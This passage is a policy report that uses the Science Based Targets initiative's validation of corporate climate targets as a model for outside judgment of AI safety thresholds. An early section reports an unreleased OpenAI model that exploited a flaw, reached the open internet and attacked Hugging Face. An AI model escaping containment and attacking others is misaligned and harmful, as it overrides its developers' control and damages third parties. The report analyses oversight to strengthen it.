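# External validation of corporate climate targets as a model for judging AI safety thresholds

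## What the Science Based Targets initiative does and why AI governance might copy it

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on the dangers those models could pose. In each policy, the company names levels of capability or risk at which it promises to act, but it mostly decides for itself whether a model has reached one. An outside body might make that decision instead, and climate policy has one that does something similar. Thousands of companies write their own targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a UK charity, decides through a subsidiary whether each target meets the charity's published criteria. Such a body is called a validator, an outsider that decides whether a commitment a company wrote for itself meets set criteria.

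### How AI companies set and judge their own thresholds

The policies are called frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. A framework links dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, to the safeguards a company must have in place before it goes further. A safety threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the framework requires action. The AI company Anthropic adopted its first framework in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the original framework defined levels of capability, set out the protections each would need, and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. Anthropic (2026) still describes the policy as voluntary.

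OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds: High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, oversees the framework and recommends which safeguards to require.

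In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to decide what its Critical threshold for cybersecurity meant in practice. One of its unreleased models exploited an unknown flaw in the company's own code, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the time OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High for cybersecurity. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this episode fell short of Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works. The same article included a more lenient reading, in which the threshold might apply only after a model had demonstrated a more serious attack, such as deep control over a computer's operating system. Neither reading was binding, because OpenAI alone decided how to interpret the threshold.

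In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in its next model, Astra. On 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said it was rewriting its safety framework. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, so a company that judges itself does not always reach the convenient answer. But within a few weeks the same company had interpreted the threshold, applied it and begun to rewrite the framework that contains it.

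Some critics had objected to this arrangement before the summer. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 forum post about a different threshold, argued that independent bodies must decide these matters because the companies have a large commercial interest in continuing. Outside evaluators already test some models, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on external review of the company's risk reports, but the companies have mostly made the final decision on thresholds themselves.

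### Delegation and its four powers

Political scientists use the term "delegation" for handing this sort of judgment to an outsider. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposed scoring agreements between states on three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is the degree to which its wording settles what the parties must do. Delegation is the degree to which the parties have empowered outsiders to implement the rules, interpret them in particular cases, settle disputes and, in some arrangements, add new rules.

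Each dimension can vary independently. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer bound its members to detailed rules but gave no outside body much authority to apply them. The Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute, is vaguely worded but interpreted by strong courts, a combination that Abbott and colleagues regard as a common and effective response to uncertainty. But in most areas of international relations, they observe, the actors an imprecise norm is meant to govern also interpret it. OpenAI was in that position in July 2026. Its framework scores low on delegation, and also on obligation except where legislators have begun to build on such frameworks, as GovAI reports they have in California, New York and the European Union.

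Abbott and colleagues deliberately excluded from their definition both how strict a rule is and whether anyone obeys it, so a company could delegate a great deal of authority over a very weak threshold. *The Concept of International Delegation*, a later law article, notes that precise rules may be a sign of low delegation, since they leave the third party less to decide.

For anyone designing a validator, "delegation" is too coarse a word. It covers at least four powers, and a company can hand over any of them while keeping the rest:

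- writing the rules that a commitment has to meet;
- judging a commitment in advance, before the company has delivered anything;
- checking conduct afterwards, against what the company promised;
- imposing a consequence when the company falls short.

If a company lets an outsider write the rules but judges its own compliance, it has probably not delegated the part its critics wanted it to.

### The SBTi: origin, legal form and size

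Four organizations launched the SBTi in 2015: CDP, which runs an environmental disclosure system for companies; the UN Global Compact, the United Nations' corporate responsibility program; the World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organization; and WWF, a conservation group. SBTi's *About us* also lists the We Mean Business Coalition, a business alliance, as a founder. The partners ran the SBTi jointly until 2023. It then incorporated in the UK as a company limited by guarantee, and representatives of the partners kept seats on its board, according to SBTi's *Corporate climate action gets a boost with upgrade to target validation*. The Charity Commission's *Science Based Targets initiative* entry dates its registration as a charity to 16 November 2023.

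The charity also set up a subsidiary, SBTi Services Limited, which charges companies to assess their targets against the standards the charity writes. This separation matters for anyone thinking of copying the model. SBTi's *Validation services* describes the subsidiary as a distinct legal entity that operates independently of the charity, although the charity owns all of it. Each also has its own expert body. According to SBTi's *Organizational governance*, a Technical Council oversees the technical content of standards, and a Validation Council inside the subsidiary oversees validation.

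The SBTi has grown quickly by its own count. Its *Trend Tracker 2025* (2026) reports that 9,764 companies had validated targets at the end of 2025, 40% more than a year earlier, and another 2,589 had only committed to set one. In January 2026 SBTi (2026) announced that the number of validated companies had passed 10,000 and that they made up more than 40% of global market capitalization. The number of validated companies was above 11,000 by June, and the undated *About us* page now puts it above 12,000.

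Only 4,299 of the 9,764 companies were what the SBTi calls corporates, a category that excludes financial institutions and small and medium-sized enterprises. Most of the others were smaller firms, for which the SBTi has a streamlined route. Europe accounted for 49% of the companies, Asia for 36% and North America for 11%. The count of validated targets measures participation, not tonnes of emissions avoided.

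These companies hand over some powers more fully than others, as the comparison with OpenAI's framework shows.

| Power | Corporate climate targets | OpenAI's safety thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | The SBTi | OpenAI |
| Judging the commitment in advance | SBTi Services | OpenAI, with advice from outside experts |
| Checking conduct afterwards | Mostly the company, through annual public reports; V2.0 of the standard adds an assessment at the end of each five-year cycle | OpenAI, with some outside testing |
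| Imposing a consequence | The SBTi, by refusing validation or changing a company's public listing | OpenAI, by withholding its own model |

The SBTi firmly holds the first two powers, but it has acquired the third only recently and partly. Before V2.0 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard, published in June 2026, its assessors reviewed a target when a company set it and again every five years, according to the law firm summary Slaughter and May's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0 published*. Joining is voluntary, and the SBTi cannot fine anyone. Its sanctions are reputational. For instance, S&P Global reported in 2023 that the SBTi's website labels a company "commitment removed" if it breaks its promise to submit a target.

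That last fact is a large part of the SBTi's appeal for AI governance. Abbott and colleagues found that strong delegation, like that given to courts, almost never occurs where legal obligation is low. AI companies have few legal obligations for now, so a court-like regulator may be hard to get. The SBTi shows that companies will accept a more modest transfer of authority without a statute. They still wrote their own climate targets but gave up the right to declare them adequate. The SBTi is also a private body with a ten-year record of decisions, disputes and corrections, which designers of a similar body for AI could study to avoid repeating its mistakes. The comparison is limited because thousands of companies volunteered for the SBTi, in part because customers and investors valued the badge, while only a handful of companies build frontier AI models.

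### What a validator does with one company's target

Larch Cycles, an invented bicycle maker, illustrates what SBTi Services decides and what it does not. Larch has 300 employees and annual sales of €60 million, and is based in a high-income country. To set a target, it must first count its emissions, which the standard accounting rules divide into three scopes. SBTi's *Target Dashboard*, the public list of companies and their targets, explains them as follows. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from sources the company owns or controls, which for Larch are the gas burners in the paint shop and the delivery vans. These emit 600 tonnes a year. Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity, heat and steam the company buys, which total 400 tonnes for Larch. Scope 3 covers the other indirect emissions up and down the value chain, such as those from smelting the aluminum for the frames and shipping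 the tires, which total 9,000 tonnes for Larch.

So scope 3 makes up 90% of Larch's total. Under the rule on the dashboard, a company's targets must cover scope 3 when it exceeds 40% of combined emissions, so Larch cannot limit its targets to the vans and the paint shop. It must also choose a base year against which to measure the reduction, and it picks 2023. In wording close to that of real entries on the dashboard, Larch commits to reduce absolute scope 1 and 2 emissions 42% by 2030 from a 2023 base year, and to reduce scope 3 emissions by the same percentage. Scopes 1 and 2 must therefore fall from 1,000 tonnes to 580, and scope 3 from 9,000 tonnes to 5,220.

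SBTi Services now decides whether those percentages, years and scopes satisfy the standard. This is validation. Cochrane (2026), in *A beginner's guide to target validation*, writing as head of customer experience at SBTi Services, distinguishes it from verification, which means confirming that existing data are accurate. Validation looks to an assumed future state. Verification typically looks back, to a base year for instance, and under the rules she describes it is optional: a company that wants it hires an independent third party before submitting its target. (The SBTi is not always so careful with the words. Its *About us* page advertises "robust verification" through SBTi Services.)

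Suppose Larch misread its meters and reported 1,000 tonnes of scope 1 and 2 emissions for 2023, when the true figure was 800. The validator approves a target of 580 tonnes as a 42% cut, but it is only a 27.5% cut from Larch's true emissions. The validator made no mistake, since the reported percentage met the criterion and it had no duty to verify the 2023 figure.

V2.0 only partly closes this gap. A company of Larch's size would have to obtain at least limited assurance of its base-year data, a lighter form of independent opinion on whether the figures are right. But SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (2026) states that neither the SBTi nor any validation body it recognizes independently verifies the emissions data. The company and any assurance provider it hires remain responsible for accuracy.

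An SBTi-like body could validate whether OpenAI's definition of Critical is strict enough, much as SBTi Services assesses Larch's 42% target. But the dispute after the Hugging Face attack was over whether an existing model had already crossed the threshold. Settling that requires establishing facts about the model, which is closer to verification and to checking conduct afterwards, the work in which the SBTi has been least involved. A validator copied from the SBTi as it stood before V2.0 would have assessed the threshold's wording but left OpenAI to decide whether Astra had crossed it.

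## Turning a global climate goal into a criterion for one company

Larch's 42% cut satisfies the SBTi because the charity's emissions pathway for most of the world economy includes the same figure. Turning a limit on global warming into a percentage for a bicycle maker takes five steps: a temperature goal, a carbon budget, a pathway over time, an allocation among companies and a minimum yearly cut. Science narrows the options at some of these steps, but everything before the final arithmetic leaves room for judgment.

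### From a temperature to a yearly percentage

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments committed to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Scientists can estimate how much worse the damage gets between those two figures, but how much damage is acceptable is a political judgment. The SBTi used both figures in its criteria for companies. According to its *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V1.2* (2024), since July 2022 it has required near-term targets for scopes 1 and 2 to match 1.5°C but has accepted well below 2°C for scope 3.

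Warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide ever emitted, so a temperature limit implies a total that the world can still emit, called its carbon budget. That relationship is physical science, but the size of the budget also depends on what odds people will accept. Counting from 2020, emitting about 500 billion tonnes leaves a 50% chance of staying within 1.5°C, and emitting about 400 billion leaves a 67% chance. The SBTi uses the larger budget and so accepts a 50% chance. Anyone who finds that too risky would use the smaller budget and arrive at a steeper cut for Larch.

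A pathway spreads the budget over time. In SBTi's *Pathway to Net Zero*, emissions from energy supply, transport, industry and buildings fall 42% by 2030 and 90% by 2050, both from 2020 levels. Total emissions depend on the timing of the cuts as well as the endpoint. If emissions fall in a straight line between those dates, they add up to 14.7 years' worth of 2020 emissions by 2050. A single straight line to the same 90% cut would add up to 16.5 years' worth, about 12% more, and would require only a 30% cut by 2030.

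Models can show which curves fit within the budget, given assumptions about technology and demand. The SBTi chose among those curves, assuming that the world would remove between 1 and 4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2050. It acknowledges that its pathways combine science with judgment. The SBTi's *Cross-sector pathway documentation* (2025) records that after the first version in 2021, SBTi staff revised the principles for selecting scenarios, the scenarios, and the method for combining them into one curve. Each revision could change the benchmark without any new measurement of the climate.

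A global pathway does not determine how much Larch should cut, because it does not divide the work among companies. By default, the SBTi requires the same percentage cut from every company. Physics does not determine which division is right, and the SBTi could instead have divided the remaining emissions by revenue, output, past responsibility or ability to pay.

The last step is to divide the total cut by the number of years. A 42% cut from 2020 to 2030 comes to 4.2% a year, and each year's cut is a share of base-year emissions, not of the previous year's. For scope 3, the weaker goal of well below 2°C gives 2.5% a year, or 25% over the same decade.

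### Absolute contraction under V1.3.1

The SBTi calls this method the absolute contraction approach because it requires a company's total emissions to fall whatever happens to its sales. Until April 2026, a company with a base year of 2020 or earlier calculated its required cut in scope 1 and 2 emissions by multiplying 4.2% by the number of years between its base year and its target year. A company with a later base year still had to reach the full 42% by 2030, so a base year of 2022 meant cutting 5.25% a year for eight years. But the percentage applied to emissions in the later base year, so a company whose emissions had risen in the meantime could still end up with a looser target.

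As 2030 approached, the adjustment for late base years produced very steep rates. SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V1.3.1 Method Appendix* (2026) gives 8.4% a year for a 2025 base year and 10.5% for 2026, and describes such rates as far beyond what net zero by 2050 or technical feasibility would imply. The replacement formula starts from the end of the journey:

yearly rate = total cut needed by the net-zero year ÷ years left until the net-zero year

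Scope 1 must fall 90% by 2050 and scope 2 must fall 100% by 2040, on the assumption that the world's power system will be clean by then. A company starting in 2025 must therefore cut scope 1 by 90 ÷ 25 = 3.6% a year and scope 2 by 100 ÷ 15 = 6.7% a year. The combined rate must be at least 4.2% a year. The table compares the old and new minimums for a 2030 target.

| Base year | Old rule, scopes 1 and 2 | New rule, all scope 1 | New rule, half scope 1 and half scope 2 | New rule, all scope 2 | New rule, scope 3 (well below 2°C) |
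|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7.0% | 4.2% | 4.86% | 6.25% | 2.88% |
| 2025 | 8.4% | 4.2% | 5.13% | 6.67% | 3.00% |
| 2026 | 10.5% | 4.2% | 5.45% | 7.14% | 3.13% |

The 4.2% and 2.5% figures remain in V1.3.1 as floors. For scope 3, the formula now gives more than the floor when the base year is recent. For scopes 1 and 2, the change made the rule much easier to meet. A company with a 2025 base year previously had to cut 42% by 2030, and now has to cut between 21% and 33%, depending on how much of its footprint is purchased energy. The SBTi (2026) left earlier targets valid, so two companies with the same base year can hold the same approval for quite different cuts.

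When the base year is older than the latest data, the company applies the yearly rate to its latest emissions to get a 2030 level, then expresses that level as a cut from the base year. If that cut is smaller than the floor, the floor applies. Suppose a company's scope 1 emissions rose from 100 tonnes in 2020 to 120 in 2025. With 2020 as its base year, the floor applies and the company must reach 58 tonnes by 2030. With 2025 as its base year, the same company must cut 21% from 120 and may still emit 95 tonnes in 2030.

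### The sectoral intensity method

Equal percentages suit some industries badly. A cement maker that has already modernized its kilns has fewer cheap cuts left than a rival that has not. For steel, cement, power and several other sectors, the SBTi therefore offers the sectoral decarbonization approach, which sets a target for emissions per unit of output (intensity) and has every company converge on the same intensity by the net-zero year. The SBTi sets out the equations in its June 2026 draft of V2.0's methods:

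- gap = the company's intensity in the base year − the sector's intensity in the net-zero year
- index = (the sector's intensity in the target year − its intensity in the net-zero year) ÷ (its intensity in the base year − its intensity in the net-zero year)
- market share term = the company's share of sector output in the base year ÷ its share in the target year
- target intensity = gap × index × market share term + the sector's intensity in the net-zero year

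In a hypothetical sector, two cement makers each produce 100 tonnes. Northkiln emits 0.80 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement and Southkiln emits 0.40, so the sector averages 0.60. The pathway sets that average at 0.35 in 2030 and 0.10 in 2050, so the index for 2030 is (0.35 − 0.10) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.5. If neither company gains market share, Northkiln's 2030 target is 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.10 = 0.45 and Southkiln's is 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.10 = 0.25. Together they would emit 70 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is what the pathway allows for 200 tonnes of cement.

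If Southkiln grows to 150 tonnes while Northkiln shrinks to 50, Southkiln's market share term falls to two thirds and its target tightens to 0.20. Northkiln's term rises to 2, and its target loosens to 0.80, the level it started at. Total emissions are still 70 tonnes. The market share term keeps the company targets within the sector's budget, but it does so by tightening the cleaner company's target when it wins customers from the dirtier one. *Grow to Zero* (2025), from the climate consultancy Carbon Trust, argues that the method disproportionately penalizes fast-growing companies with cleaner operations. V2.0 partly addresses this objection by capping the term at 1, so that Northkiln would have to reach 0.45 even while shrinking, but the cap doesn't loosen Southkiln's target.

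Other intensity targets have no such term. For scope 3, V1.3.1 also lets a company cut emissions per physical unit or per unit of value added by at least 7% a year, according to a summary by Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2026). If the company grows 10% a year and cuts at that minimum rate, its emissions rise about 2.3% a year, or 12% over five years. The Carbon Trust criticizes the SBTi for not adequately limiting such absolute increases, which the Trust would accept mainly for firms that sell climate solutions.

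### How much of its footprint a company must cover

A yearly rate means little until someone decides which emissions it applies to. SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Criteria Version 1.2* (2024) set the thresholds, and V1.3.1 kept them:

- Targets must cover at least 95% of combined scope 1 and 2 emissions.
- A near-term scope 3 target is compulsory for companies that reach the 40% trigger, as Larch does, and for all sellers and distributors of fossil fuels, whose target must cover the use of their products.
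- Near-term scope 3 targets must cover at least 67% of scope 3 emissions, and long-term targets at least 90%.

The overall cut is the share of emissions covered multiplied by the percentage cut in that share. Larch could have covered only 6,030 of its 9,000 tonnes of scope 3 emissions and promised to cut that part by 25%. Its total scope 3 emissions would then have had to fall by about 1,500 tonnes, or 17%. Larch actually promised to cut all its scope 3 emissions by 42%, far more than the minimum, although both targets would count as validated.

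Under V1.3.1, a company could also set a scope 3 target without promising a reduction in tonnes. It could commit instead that suppliers or customers responsible for a stated share of its emissions will set their own science-based targets. The company's emissions attributed to those suppliers or customers count toward the 67%.

### Shein's minimum and H&M's label

Shein, the online fast-fashion retailer, announced that the SBTi had approved its targets to cut scope 1 and 2 emissions by 42% and scope 3 emissions by 25% by 2030, from a 2023 base year. Under the old rule for late base years, the minimum for scopes 1 and 2 was a full ten years of cuts at 4.2% a year, or 42%, which Shein would have to deliver in seven years at 6% a year. For scope 3, ten years at 2.5% gives 25%, or about 3.6% a year over the seven years.

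The approved figures equal the minimum in both cases. Shein also easily met the coverage requirement, since the two largest categories in its scope 3 target, purchased goods and upstream transport, made up about 96% of its emissions in 2024.

Shein's own operations and purchased energy (scopes 1 and 2) accounted for well under 1% of its 2021 emissions, judging by the shares that Bizcommunity reported. Nearly all of its footprint therefore falls under the weaker rate rather than the one that matches 1.5°C. Overall, the company promised to cut its emissions by about 25%.

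The size of that cut depends on the base year. Shein had announced the same two percentages earlier, together with its emissions inventory for 2021, according to Pandaily's *SHEIN Targets 25% Drop in Greenhouse Gas Emissions Across Value Chain*. In *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, an analysis for the German research organization NewClimate Institute, Hans and Mooldijk (2026) point out that the approved target allows Shein to more than double its emissions by 2030 compared with 2021. If emissions in 2021 are set at 100, a 25% cut from that level would have left 75, whereas the approved cut from 2023 leaves more than 200. Emissions in 2023 must therefore have been at least about 2.7 times those of 2021.

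Hans and Mooldijk's larger complaint is that the SBTi's 1.5°C validation puts Shein in the same category as H&M Group, which has a target to cut emissions 56% by 2030. H&M backs its target with a commitment to buy 100% renewable electricity across its supply chain, and this year it became the first major fashion brand to publish detailed data on its supply chain's energy use. Shein has made the 100% commitment only for its own operations, although the researchers attribute 95% of its emissions to its value chain. A customer who looks only for the validation cannot tell these strategies apart. Hans and Mooldijk suggest that the SBTi add a higher tier, such as a "Gold" validation.

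The validator compared two percentages with two minimums, and they matched, so nothing here suggests that it made a mistake. The UNFCCC's *Fashion Industry Charter for Climate Action* lets signatories choose between SBTi-approved targets and an absolute cut of at least 50% across all three scopes by 2030, from a base year no earlier than 2019. Shein's approved target would satisfy the first option but fall far short of the second.

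### V2.0's menu of methods

Companies can submit targets under V2.0 from 1 February 2027 and must do so from 1 February 2028, according to SBTi's *The Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 1.3.1*. As Slaughter and May point out, V2.0 drops the wording that tied company targets to 1.5°C. Targets now start from the aim of net zero by 2050, and the temperature goal affects them only through the pathways the SBTi approves.

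SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0 Criteria* (2026) requires near-term targets for all of a company's scope 1 emissions and offers three ways to set them.

Linear contraction draws a straight line from a company's current emissions to the emissions it is still allowed in its net-zero year. For ordinary operations that residual is zero, so a company starting in 2025 must cut 4% a year, or 20% in five years, slightly less than the V1.3.1 floor. A company with several activities calculates each one separately and adds the results. In the SBTi's example, a company emits 80 tonnes from cement, which must fall to 5 by 2050, and 20 tonnes from machinery, which must fall to zero by 2040. The yearly cuts are 3 tonnes and 1.33 tonnes. By 2030 that leaves 65 tonnes and 13.3 tonnes, a total reduction of 21.7%. The draft for public comment gives 26.6% because it miscalculates 80 minus 15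 as 60.

The sectoral intensity method remains for heavy industry, with the cap on market share described above.

The new asset decarbonization plan suits companies whose emissions come from a few large machines and therefore fall in steps, when the company closes or refits a furnace, for example. The company may schedule closures by milestone. Each asset must then close by the end of its technical life, the company's net-zero year or a date set by the SBTi, whichever comes first. Or the company may work within a company-wide carbon budget. Suppose a kiln emits 100,000 tonnes a year, and its budget equals the emissions along a straight line to zero over 25 years, which is 1.25 million tonnes. The kiln could stay within budget by running unchanged for twelve and a half years and then shutting, with no cut in its first two five-year cycles. A real budget would come from the sector's pathway,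 so the dates would differ. Perhaps for this reason, the SBTi requires larger companies that choose this method or the intensity method to also set a long-term scope 1 target, and every company that uses either method must publish a transition plan at validation.

For scope 3, V2.0 removes the 40% trigger. SBTi's *Towards a focused and flexible framework for scope 3 targets* explains that targets become mandatory for all Category A companies, the larger ones. Larch belongs in that category because it is based in a high-income country and exceeds two of the size limits, €50 million in sales and 250 employees. Its targets must cover every category of scope 3 that makes up 5% or more of the scope 3 total, with exclusions for such things as employee commuting. It can then choose among three routes:

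- an absolute cut in all the covered emissions along a straight line;
- a rising share of direct suppliers or customers that are in transition or already aligned with net zero;
- separate targets for particular categories or activities, such as the steel it buys, the shipping it uses or the products it sells.

The supplier route instead requires every company to reach the same share of aligned suppliers by the target year, wherever it started. In the SBTi's illustration, a company with 15% aligned suppliers in 2025 has to reach 70% by 2030, while one already at 70% only has to stay there. Hans and Mooldijk know of little empirical evidence that targets of this kind work. They also worry about an exception for emissions from the use of sold products. If a company shows that no standard option can reasonably apply, it may address an equal amount of emissions elsewhere, or ask to replace its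 near-term target with a long-term one and a plan. Product use could account for most of the emissions of a company that makes cars or boilers.

### Objections to the allocation step

Academic critics have focused on the allocation methods. Bjørn and co-authors compared seven of these methods in 2021, and Rekker and co-authors added to the criticism in 2022.

Requiring every company to cut emissions by the same percentage favors those that polluted most in the base year. If two firms make the same number of bicycles, one emitting 1,000 tonnes and the other 500, a 42% cut leaves the first with 580 tonnes and the second with 290. The first may still emit twice as much for the same output. However, the rule needs no forecast and no agreed unit of production, so a validator can check it in minutes. The sectoral method treats the two firms more fairly but needs both a forecast and an agreed unit.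 Tonnes work for cement, while they are much less useful for fashion, and a validator has little means of testing a company's prediction of its own market share.

A second difficulty is that the global pathway holds only if the companies' allowances sum to it, and start-ups have no base-year emissions to cut. Later base years are a bigger problem, as the company that grew from 100 to 120 tonnes illustrates. V2.0 makes the most recent year the normal base year for everyone, and its linear contraction method doesn't count what a company emitted between the start of the pathway and that year. An early draft of SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Appendix 1* included a "Budget-Conserving Contraction" method for scope 1, but by November 2025 the appendix listed only the three methods that are in the final standard.

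Global carbon dioxide emissions are about 40 billion tonnes a year, so the world used about 200 billion tonnes of the 500 billion tonne budget from 2020 to 2025. Cutting emissions in a straight line from 40 billion tonnes in 2025 to zero in 2050 would add another 500 billion. The total of about 700 billion tonnes exceeds the budget by about 40%, even if every emitter follows the line. Sectoral pathways and faster cuts in electricity would reduce the excess, and the SBTi could fairly reply that a steeper path would not cut emissions if no company could follow it. But that is an argument about feasibility, and meeting such a target does not mean a company has stayed within its share of the original budget.

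Letting companies choose their method can also allow more total emissions than any single method would if every company used it. Under V1.2, only power generators and companies in forestry, land and agriculture had to use their sector's pathway, and most others could choose the cross-sector rate instead. On the invented figures above, Northkiln would need a 44% cut under the sectoral method but only 21% under absolute contraction from a 2025 base year, so it would have little reason to choose the sectoral method. Researchers have not yet settled whether one method can combine several principles of fairness without contradicting itself, or whether a single curved scenario would serve companies better than a straight line drawn through many.

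## Reviewing a submitted target

After Larch chooses a method and calculates its percentages, SBTi Services decides whether the targets meet the criteria. Its staff do a desk review, comparing the company's submission with a published checklist.

### From registration to decision

Larch first registers in an online portal. SBTi Services checks that the company is eligible and classes it as a corporate, a financial institution or a small or medium-sized enterprise. According to *SBTの手続き* (2026), a guide to the procedure from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, registration stays private and does not oblige a company to go further. Larch then enters its emissions inventory and proposed targets, answers questions about how it will meet and report on them, pays a fee and signs a contract. An initial screening catches incomplete forms and targets that fail a few basic criteria.

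A lead reviewer reads the submission alongside Larch's public documents, such as its sustainability and financial reports, looking for gaps in the inventory and for figures out of line with those of similar companies. Early on, the lead reviewer calls Larch to discuss queries and possible failures. A peer reviewer then reviews the submission independently. If questions remain, Larch receives an interim report listing them and can answer them or correct its forms. The two reviewers must agree on a recommendation, and a validator, who is a manager or senior colleague, makes the final decision. Under SBTi's *Target Validation Protocol* (2019), the team for each submission consisted of a lead reviewer and an approver who acted as peer reviewer.

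According to Japan's ministry, the standard review takes 40 to 60 business days from the start of the contract for corporates, 60 for financial institutions and at most 21 for small companies. By January 2026 the average for corporates had fallen to 47 days, less than half the June 2024 figure, and Cochrane expected a new 30-day schedule to reduce it further. SBTi's *The target validation process* gives companies two business days to answer each query if they want a result on time, and missing a reviewer's deadline is a ground for rejection.

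If SBTi Services approves the targets, Larch receives a report that summarizes its inventory and assesses the targets against each requirement. If Larch doesn't publish the targets on the Target Dashboard within six months, the approval lapses and it must apply again. The dashboard shows each target's wording, scopes, base and target years, and temperature classification, but not the evidence, which the SBTi keeps confidential under the contract.

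The SBTi emails feedback privately to a rejected company and encourages it to revise its targets and resubmit. It doesn't announce rejections, so the dashboard can't be used to calculate a rejection rate. Even a published rate would be hard to interpret, because companies can read the checklist before they apply. A low rate might mean that reviewers are lenient or that companies submit only what they know will pass. The number of targets that became stricter during review would be more useful.

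The usual remedy for a company that disagrees with a decision is to resubmit its target. The charity refers complaints about SBTi Services to the subsidiary's own complaints procedure. The Validation Council, which sits above the reviewers, approves the review procedure and, under SBTi's *Validation Council Terms of Reference*, monitors and resolves problems of impartiality and fairness. SBTi Services may also re-examine a validated target after a third party's allegation or as part of a random audit.

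### What the reviewer sees

Reviewers rely heavily on the company's own statements. SBTi Services' *Criteria Assessment Indicators* (2024) lists the minimum evidence for each requirement, and for many of them a written confirmation is enough. Larch, for example, only has to confirm that its inventory includes all its subsidiaries and all seven greenhouse gases. Other requirements call for something a reviewer can examine, such as a chart of the group's structure, a list of recent mergers and sales, or an estimate in tonnes of the emissions the company has left out.

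A reviewer can therefore catch an omission if it shows up somewhere else, such as in an annual report that mentions a factory missing from the chart. Larch's misread meters would not show up elsewhere. The main deterrent is the contract, which lets SBTi Services suspend or void the process if it finds inaccurate, incomplete or forged information.

Cochrane calls the review a "limited-assurance decision process". The phrase could easily mislead, because limited assurance usually describes an auditor's opinion that, after some checking, nothing in the data points to a serious error. That is weaker than an opinion that the figures are right. SBTi Services gives neither opinion on Larch's emissions. Cochrane explains that the process assesses whether the submitted targets meet the minimum requirements of the relevant standard, using the prescribed method and the checklist. A customer who takes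 the validation to mean that someone has audited Larch's 1,000 tonnes is mistaken.

### Turning a criterion into a yes-or-no check

The checklist breaks each criterion into indicators and, for each indicator, describes the check and the evidence a company must provide. The SBTi first published it in December 2023, before SBTi Services took over validation, and presented it as a formal version of what reviewers already did. Under the October 2024 edition, which runs to more than 270 pages, a company must meet every indicator that applies to it.

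The 40% trigger for scope 3 targets, a near-term criterion in V1.3.1 and its predecessors, has four indicators:

- The company has disclosed its whole inventory.
- If it sells or distributes fossil fuels, it has set a separate target for their use, whatever their share of its emissions.
- If scope 3 reaches 40% of the total, it has set a scope 3 target.
- The same test applies to the most recent year's figures, so a company cannot escape by pointing to an older year with a lower share.

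A footnote rounds a scope 3 share of 39.9% up to 40%, the level at which a company must set a scope 3 target. For example, a company that emits 6,000 tonnes in scopes 1 and 2 needs no scope 3 target if it reports 3,983 tonnes of scope 3 emissions (39.898% of its total). If it reports 3,984 tonnes (39.904%), it must set a target covering at least two thirds of its scope 3 emissions.

Any two reviewers with the same form will reach the same answer, and the company can work it out before applying. But the answer depends on the accuracy of the 3,983-tonne scope 3 figure. Companies often estimate scope 3 from industry averages, so the true figure could easily be hundreds of tonnes higher, and a precise rule can't correct that error. V2.0 removes the 40% trigger, so an error in the estimate can no longer put a company on the wrong side of it.

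### Small companies and the two categories in V2.0

Under the existing rules, smaller firms can skip the standard review and choose from several predefined targets for scopes 1 and 2. SBTi Services approves the choice after a due diligence review and payment. The firms must promise to measure and reduce scope 3 emissions but don't need a numerical near-term target for them. Because the options are preset, no reviewer has to judge whether a target is ambitious enough. For many of the small firms in the SBTi's count, "validated" probably refers to this simpler check.

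SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026) divides companies into Categories A and B. A company in any country is in Category A if it has a turnover of at least €450 million or at least 1,000 full-time staff. A company in a high-income country is also in Category A if it emits at least 10,000 tonnes in scopes 1 and 2, or if it meets two of three conditions: a balance sheet of at least €25 million, a turnover of at least €50 million and at least 250 staff. All other companies are in Category B.

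| Requirement under V2.0 | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 targets | Required | Required |
| Scope 3 targets | Required | Optional |
| Independent assurance of base-year data | Required, limited assurance | Optional |
| Transition plan | Must write and publish one | Must write one; publication usually optional |

The SBTi measures size across the whole corporate group, averages the last two years' accounts and fixes the category for the five-year cycle. It assigns country by where the ultimate parent company is incorporated. Larch is in Category A only because its parent is incorporated in a high-income country. If the parent were incorporated in a middle-income country, Larch would be in Category B and could leave out scope 3, which is 90% of its footprint.

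SBTi's *Basis for Conclusions Report* (2026) justifies lighter assurance for smaller firms by citing the cost of assurance and these firms' limited access to qualified auditors. This is reasonable when thousands of small companies apply, each with modest emissions. The same approach would work badly for AI if it were based on staff numbers, since a small laboratory could train a dangerous model.

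### The mock validation of late 2025

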